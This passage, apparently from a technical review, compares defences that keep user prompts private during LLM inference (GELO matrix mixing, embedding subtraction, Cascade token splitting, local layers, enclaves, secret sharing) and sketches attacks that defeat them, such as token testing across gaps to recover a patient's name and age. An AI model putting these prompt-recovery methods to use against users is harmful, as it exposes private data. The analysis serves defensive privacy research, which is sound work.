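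The score also poorly predicts what an attacker can do. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary pretrained model, scored 8.3 in its middle layer, but the attacker still succeeded 100% of the time against the noise shape behind that score, even at the highest level tested. The split-memory models score higher, and Bell plots one of them in the region that is both moderately useful and moderately private. But the trunk still needs protection, because in the models with the narrower trunk, 9% to 16% of the squared difference between prompts remained in the 128 directions that matter most for prediction.

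### Where altered states might still work

The finding that no noise level is both useful and private applies to Gaussian noise added to ordinary models. Bell also tried compressing GPT-2's states to between 16 and 128 numbers, adding noise to those and expanding them again. None of the 44 settings was both useful and private. But even without noise, the best agreement with the clean model was 41.5%, so compression alone had made the model too inaccurate to be useful. Larger networks might compress the states better.

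In the noise tests, the later layers had also been trained only on clean states. A model trained on noisy states might tolerate more noise, but an attacker could train on noisy states too.

Some recipients of hidden states don't need to predict the next token. An auditor, for example, may only need to know whether a user tried to get round a model's safety training. The auditor might still be able to tell this from states with enough noise to hide names and account numbers. The tests discussed here don't cover this case.

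Noise is harder to use, however, when the server has to write the reply, because the reply may depend on the details the noise is meant to hide. If Maria Lopez asks whether chest pain at night is more worrying at 47 than at 30, noise that hid her age from the server would also spoil the answer.

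## Defences that hide, divide or encrypt the states

Other defences try to hide the prompt without making the model's reply worse. Some disguise the states in a way that a trusted machine can undo, and others divide the states among several machines so that none receives all of them.

### Mixing states with a secret matrix

Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, consider a cloud with a few secure graphics cards and many ordinary ones. A secure card has a trusted execution environment, or enclave, and holds the users' prompts. It passes some of the work to an ordinary card in four steps:

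1. The secure card stacks n hidden states, usually from several users, as the rows of a matrix H.
2. It draws a random invertible matrix A, which it uses for this batch only, and sends U = AH.
3. The ordinary card multiplies U by a public weight matrix W and returns UW.
4. The secure card multiplies the result by A⁻¹ and gets A⁻¹(AHW) = HW, which is what it needed.

The ordinary card has U and W but not A or H. Each row of U is a weighted sum of all the states in the batch. Suppose the batch has two states, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The secure card sends their sum, (1, 1, 3), and the first plus twice the second, (1, 2, 4). The states (2, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 3) would give the same two rows with different weights. In general, AH = (AR⁻¹)(RH) for any invertible matrix R, so the product alone doesn't determine H.

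This argument treats every matrix as a possible H, but H can contain only states that the model computes from real tokens. In the example, the third entry of each original state equals twice the first plus the second, and mixing preserves that pattern. An attacker who knows the weights could compute a candidate token's state and rule the token out if the state breaks the pattern, as (1, 0, 1) does.

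With 512 states of 4,096 numbers each, the rows of U span at most 512 of 4,096 dimensions. A wrong candidate's state would lie in that span only by coincidence, so the attacker could test tokens one at a time, much as in the exact attacks. Rounding errors might make the test less reliable, and it would fail for batches of 4,096 or more independent rows, which span the whole space. Belikov and Fedotov acknowledge that the mixing preserves some properties, but this attack isn't among those they tried.

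The first attack tested on the mixed states was blind source separation, a family of methods for problems such as separating several voices recorded by several microphones. When mixing was the only protection, the states recovered by the best method had a median cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 to the true ones. The defence therefore adds "shield" rows, random vectors that make up about 5% of the batch. With shields ten times as long as a normal state, at least 95% of the recovered states had similarities below 0.28.

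The attacks did worse when the attacker already knew some of the states. Knowing 100 of them lowered the 95th percentile of similarity for the unknown states from 0.34 to about 0.2. This more likely reveals a weakness in the attacks, since an attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, though the paper presents it as a strength of GELO.

The group also trained a 60-million-parameter transformer on mixed batches. One version had to identify the texts in each batch. Against the shields that had defeated signal separation, it gave 50% of its probability to the right texts, compared with 6% by chance.

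A second version was designed to recover individual states. With four texts of 64 tokens in a batch and weaker shields in place, it assigned the correct states 27% to 41% of the probability, compared with 6.5% by chance. With 32 to 64 texts of at most eight tokens, it assigned them no more than about 7%, even without shields. Belikov and Fedotov conclude that the main protection comes from mixing many texts. A long medical letter from one user would get less protection from this. The attacker was small, with an internal width of 384 for states of 4,096 numbers, and it did not run candidate tokens through the public model.

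For batches of up to 4,096 rows, mixing added 20% to 33% to the time needed to send the same work out undisguised. A working prototype processed 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 when one card ran everything. The group attributes the slowdown to unoptimised data transfer. GELO also leaves most of the work on the secure card, because it sends out only the attention projections. By the paper's count for Llama-2-7B, these projections take about 67 million multiplications per token, while the feed-forward step takes 135 million.

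### Removing the token's own embedding

In *LLMs are Privacy Erasable* (Ye and Luo, 2025), the user's device changes the states, and the change is never undone. The device runs the first ten layers, then subtracts each token's embedding from its state, since the state still contains that embedding. It sends the results to a server that has all the weights.

In a test on Llama-3-8B, subtraction cut the ROUGE-L of an optimisation attack from 96% to 20%. But an attacker who knows about the subtraction can apply it to each guess too, and this brought ROUGE-L up to 100%. Ye and Luo therefore also subtract a random mixture of five token embeddings:

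sent state = h − x − δ(w₁E(r₁) + … + w₅E(r₅)).

Here h is the original state, E(r) is the embedding of a randomly chosen token r, each weight w is between 0 and 1, and δ sets the size of the mixture. The device draws new tokens and weights for every position.

With this addition, the attack's ROUGE-L on Llama-3-8B fell from 90–96% to 6–30% across seven benchmarks. The model still solved 78.6% of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.5% without the defence. Gaussian noise that gave similar protection cut the mathematics score to 53.1%.

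As with PriPert, the good answers are a reason to doubt the protection, because the server's model must have received the numbers in the problems. A curious server might not need inversion if it can get its own model to repeat the protected text.

Token testing would challenge this defence more than the attacks in the paper do. The random mixture is about a quarter as long as the state. If it pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its component towards any particular wrong candidate would typically be 1/64 of its length, or 0.4% of the state's length. An attacker who picked the nearest candidate would then usually be right unless the candidates' states were within about 4% of each other. This estimate is rough because embeddings don't point in perfectly random directions, but it suggests the defence is fragile.

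Ye and Luo also set a lenient standard for privacy. They consider a ROUGE-L of up to 50% safe. In their example at 49%, about a television series, a reader of the reconstruction can still correctly make out that a season "concluded on March" 10 in a year ending in 17.

The ten layers need about 4 GB of memory for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 1 GB with 4-bit weights. The paper does not prove security and leaves a formal analysis to future work.

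### Dividing the prompt among machines

The exact attacks need a state for every position, or at least small gaps between the known ones. In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) use this requirement to defend against their own attack. They give each of several computing nodes the states for only some positions. Most steps in a transformer process each position separately, so a node can do those steps alone.

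Attention needs information from other positions, and a second set of nodes handles it. Each attention node receives the queries from one share of the prompt and the keys and values from another. It returns an average o of the values and the sum s of the exponentials that served as weights. The computing node combines the results from all shares k as

Σₖ sₖoₖ / Σₖ sₖ,

which is exactly what ordinary attention would have produced. The model's answers therefore don't get worse.

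Each computing node starts with unaltered token embeddings, so it can look up the tokens in its share of the prompt. If three nodes take turns receiving two tokens each, the prompt "My name is Maria Lopez, I am 47 years old, and my chest hurts at night." divides as follows.

| Node | Positions | Text it can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 7–8, 13–14, 19–20 | My name … I am … , and … night. |
| 2 | 3–4, 9–10, 15–16 | is Maria … 47 … my chest |
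| 3 | 5–6, 11–12, 17–18 | Lopez, … years old … hurts at |

Node 2 learns her first name, her age and the part of the body she is asking about without any attack.

A node can try to recover the rest by guessing the missing tokens and checking whether they produce its next known state. With a vocabulary of V tokens, finding g missing tokens in one gap takes up to V^g tests. For the four tokens before "Lopez", the maximum is more than 10²¹ with Gemma's vocabulary. Thomas and colleagues suggest that an attacker probably can't complete the search for g = 3.

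That limit assumes that the attacker doesn't try likely tokens first. Whoever runs node 3 could guess that the prompt begins "My name is", try common first names before "Lopez", and keep the one that reproduces the node's state. They could then find the age by testing about a hundred numbers in "I am … years old". Small gaps are therefore unsafe against an attacker who tests likely tokens first, as the group's original attack does.

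Larger gaps are much safer for long prompts. With eight nodes and clusters of eight tokens, each node misses 56 tokens between clusters, far too many to guess in ordinary prose. But larger clusters expose longer phrases. In the Maria Lopez prompt, the first node would recover "My name is Maria Lopez, I am", and the second her age and "my chest".

A separate account by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, also titled *Cascade*, reports how accurately trained models filled the gaps. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for a model that used the states after the first layer.

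| Tokens per cluster | 4 nodes | 8 nodes | 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 47% | 35% |
| 4 | 43% | 29% | 23% |
| 8 | 36% | 22% | 19% |

These tests cover only early states. In deeper layers, attention has had more chances to carry details to other positions. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered a PIN's digits from a state well after the PIN, so the states of a node that never received an account number might still contain traces of it. A low average score also doesn't rule out that a node has recovered a name or a diagnosis.

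If all the computing nodes collude, they have every embedding and can look up the full prompt. Even two colluding nodes can recover a lot of text. In the example, nodes 2 and 3 would together recover "is Maria Lopez", "47 years old" and "my chest hurts at".

Each attention node receives parts of two shares, so the group divides the shares further to limit the information each node gets. With eight computing nodes and each share split four ways, the design needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 attention nodes. Some could safely run on the same machine because they receive the same two parts, but finding enough independent operators would still be hard. The group's timing test with eight computing nodes used 18 machines, so some machines must have acted as several nodes.

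In that test, Cascade took 1.58 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Large and sent 0.2 GB over the network. Ordinary inference took 0.27 seconds. Of two cryptographic systems, Puma took 74 seconds and sent 27 GB, and MPCFormer took 141 seconds and sent 33 GB.

### Keeping more layers on the device

In ordinary split inference, the user can choose how many layers to run locally. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* tested the effect of this choice on Mistral 7B by training a small decoder to identify tokens from the states sent to the cloud. The decoder identified 59% of tokens with two local layers, about 44% with four or six, and 35% with eight.

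The decoder had about 880 training examples for a vocabulary of 32,000, so most tokens never appeared in its training data. The results also varied by about ten percentage points between runs. With about 200 examples of each token, Luo and colleagues exceeded 90% accuracy at every layer they tested. Accuracy may therefore have declined with depth mostly because deep states are harder to learn from a few examples.

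Depth hinders an attacker less if they know the local weights. In Ye and Luo's test on undefended Llama-3-8B states, recovering prompts by optimisation gave a ROUGE-L of 100% after ten layers, 92% after 15 and 73% after 25.

The split-inference paper assumes that the cloud doesn't know the local weights, so a user of a public model would have to fine-tune the local layers and keep the new weights secret. Even then, a cloud operator who obtained text and its matching hidden states could train a decoder without the weights. For example, if a vendor gave all its customers the same private layers, the operator could get this data by becoming a customer.

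Running another layer locally adds only about 3 milliseconds per token, compared with about 78 for each trip over the network. The system produced 8.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, a technique for producing several tokens per trip. But the local graphics card could run all of Mistral 7B at about 39 tokens per second, with no hidden states leaving the machine. Splitting therefore makes sense only for models that are too large for the user's hardware, and the paper estimates 6 to 7 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model.

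### Secure enclaves

Before sending a prompt to an enclave, the user's software requests remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it has loaded. If the program is the expected one, the software opens an encrypted connection to it. Talaria, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), starts with this check.

If every layer runs inside the enclave, the cloud operator receives no hidden states to invert. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program in the enclave, and to rely on the hardware having no exploitable flaws. Encrypting memory doesn't prevent leaks through timing or electromagnetic signals, which Belikov and Fedotov exclude from their analysis.

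*SpliTEE* (2026) measured this slowdown with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Inference inside an enclave on an Intel processor was about 14 times slower than on an unprotected graphics card. Inference on a processor without an enclave was 13 times slower, so nearly all the slowdown came from not using a graphics card. Secure graphics cards should reduce it, but GELO addresses the problem that a cloud may have only a few of them.

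SpliTEE and Talaria both keep private data in the enclave and send heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. SpliTEE can add noise to the data it sends, while Talaria disguises it. This saves time, but the user must again consider what someone with access to the GPU could learn.

### Computing on secret shares

In secure multi-party computation, which doesn't rely on a sealed chip, the user splits each number into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. Suppose the servers keep only the last three digits of any sum. The user can split the age 47 into 812 and 235, which add up to 1,047, or 47 once the leading 1 is dropped. The first share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, whatever the age, so 812 alone gives no information about the age.

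The servers can still calculate with the shares. To multiply the age by 3, each server multiplies its own share, giving 436 and 705. These add up to 1,141, so the answer is 141, or 3 × 47. Matrix products with public weights work the same way. Activation functions and the exponentials in attention are harder because the servers have to exchange many messages to compute them without revealing the numbers.

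Protocols of this kind come with a proof that each server learns nothing about the prompt beyond agreed details such as its length. The proof assumes that the servers don't pool their shares, since anyone with both can add them to recover the original values. Many protocols, including Puma, also assume that the servers follow the rules. Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers that only the user can decrypt, so its security depends on the encryption being hard to break.

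*From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, reports that Puma takes about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. One graphics card in the split-inference test produced 39 tokens per second, which is roughly 12,000 times faster, although the hardware differed. *PermLLM* took 3 seconds per token with a 6-billion-parameter model, but it gained that speed by revealing shuffled values, which Thomas and colleagues later decoded.

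Newer systems are faster, at least on small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers, each with a recent workstation graphics card, and processes 128 tokens with BERT-Large in 3.0 seconds. The servers exchange 2.4 GB per run, and each run also needs 37 GB of keys prepared in advance. BERT-Large is far smaller than a modern chatbot and doesn't generate text one token at a time, so this result doesn't show that private chat is practical. According to the survey, most tests of cryptographic inference still use models no larger than about this size.

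Published estimates of the slowdown vary widely. The split-inference paper puts it at 8 to 50 times for multi-party computation, but doesn't measure it. In the BERT-Large test by Thomas and colleagues, Puma was about 270 times slower than ordinary inference and MPCFormer about 520 times slower. Puma takes five minutes to generate each token with a 7-billion-parameter model, which implies a slowdown of thousands of times.

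### Proofs and failed attacks

Unlike a list of failed attacks, a security proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided they respect its assumptions. The permutation schemes had also withstood a list of attacks before Thomas and colleagues broke them by sorting the shuffled numbers.

A proof can also be correct without showing that prompts are safe. GELO's mixing leaves an arbitrary matrix undetermined, but an eavesdropper only has to choose among the states that real prompts produce. Belikov and Fedotov say they offer no cryptographic proof for GELO, and Thomas and colleagues say the same of Cascade. The proof for secret sharing covers the actual numbers each server receives, so knowing the model's weights or vocabulary doesn't help a server working alone.

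| Approach | What the user must assume | Attacks tested | Measured cost | Proof that the prompt stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELO | the enclave is secure and the mixing matrix stays secret | signal separation, known states, 60-million-parameter transformer | 20–33% extra for most batch sizes; prototype 5.5 times slower | no |
| Subtracted and random embeddings | the server can't see past the random mixture | optimisation, earlier inversion attacks | ten layers on the device; about 4 GB for an 8B model | no |
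| Cascade | nodes don't collude, and their own tokens reveal little | token testing across gaps, trained gap-filling | about 6 times slower on BERT-Large with eight nodes | no |
| More local layers | the cloud can't learn or imitate the local layers | one small trained decoder | about 3 ms per layer per token, plus network delay | no |
| Whole model in an enclave | the chip, its maker and the loaded program are trustworthy | none in the speed tests described here | about 14 times slower on a processor than on a graphics card | no; depends on the hardware |
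| Multi-party computation | servers don't collude and, in many protocols, follow the rules | not needed for attacks the proof covers | Puma: 5 minutes per token, 7B model; FuseFSS: 3.0 seconds for 128 tokens, BERT-Large | yes, under these assumptions |
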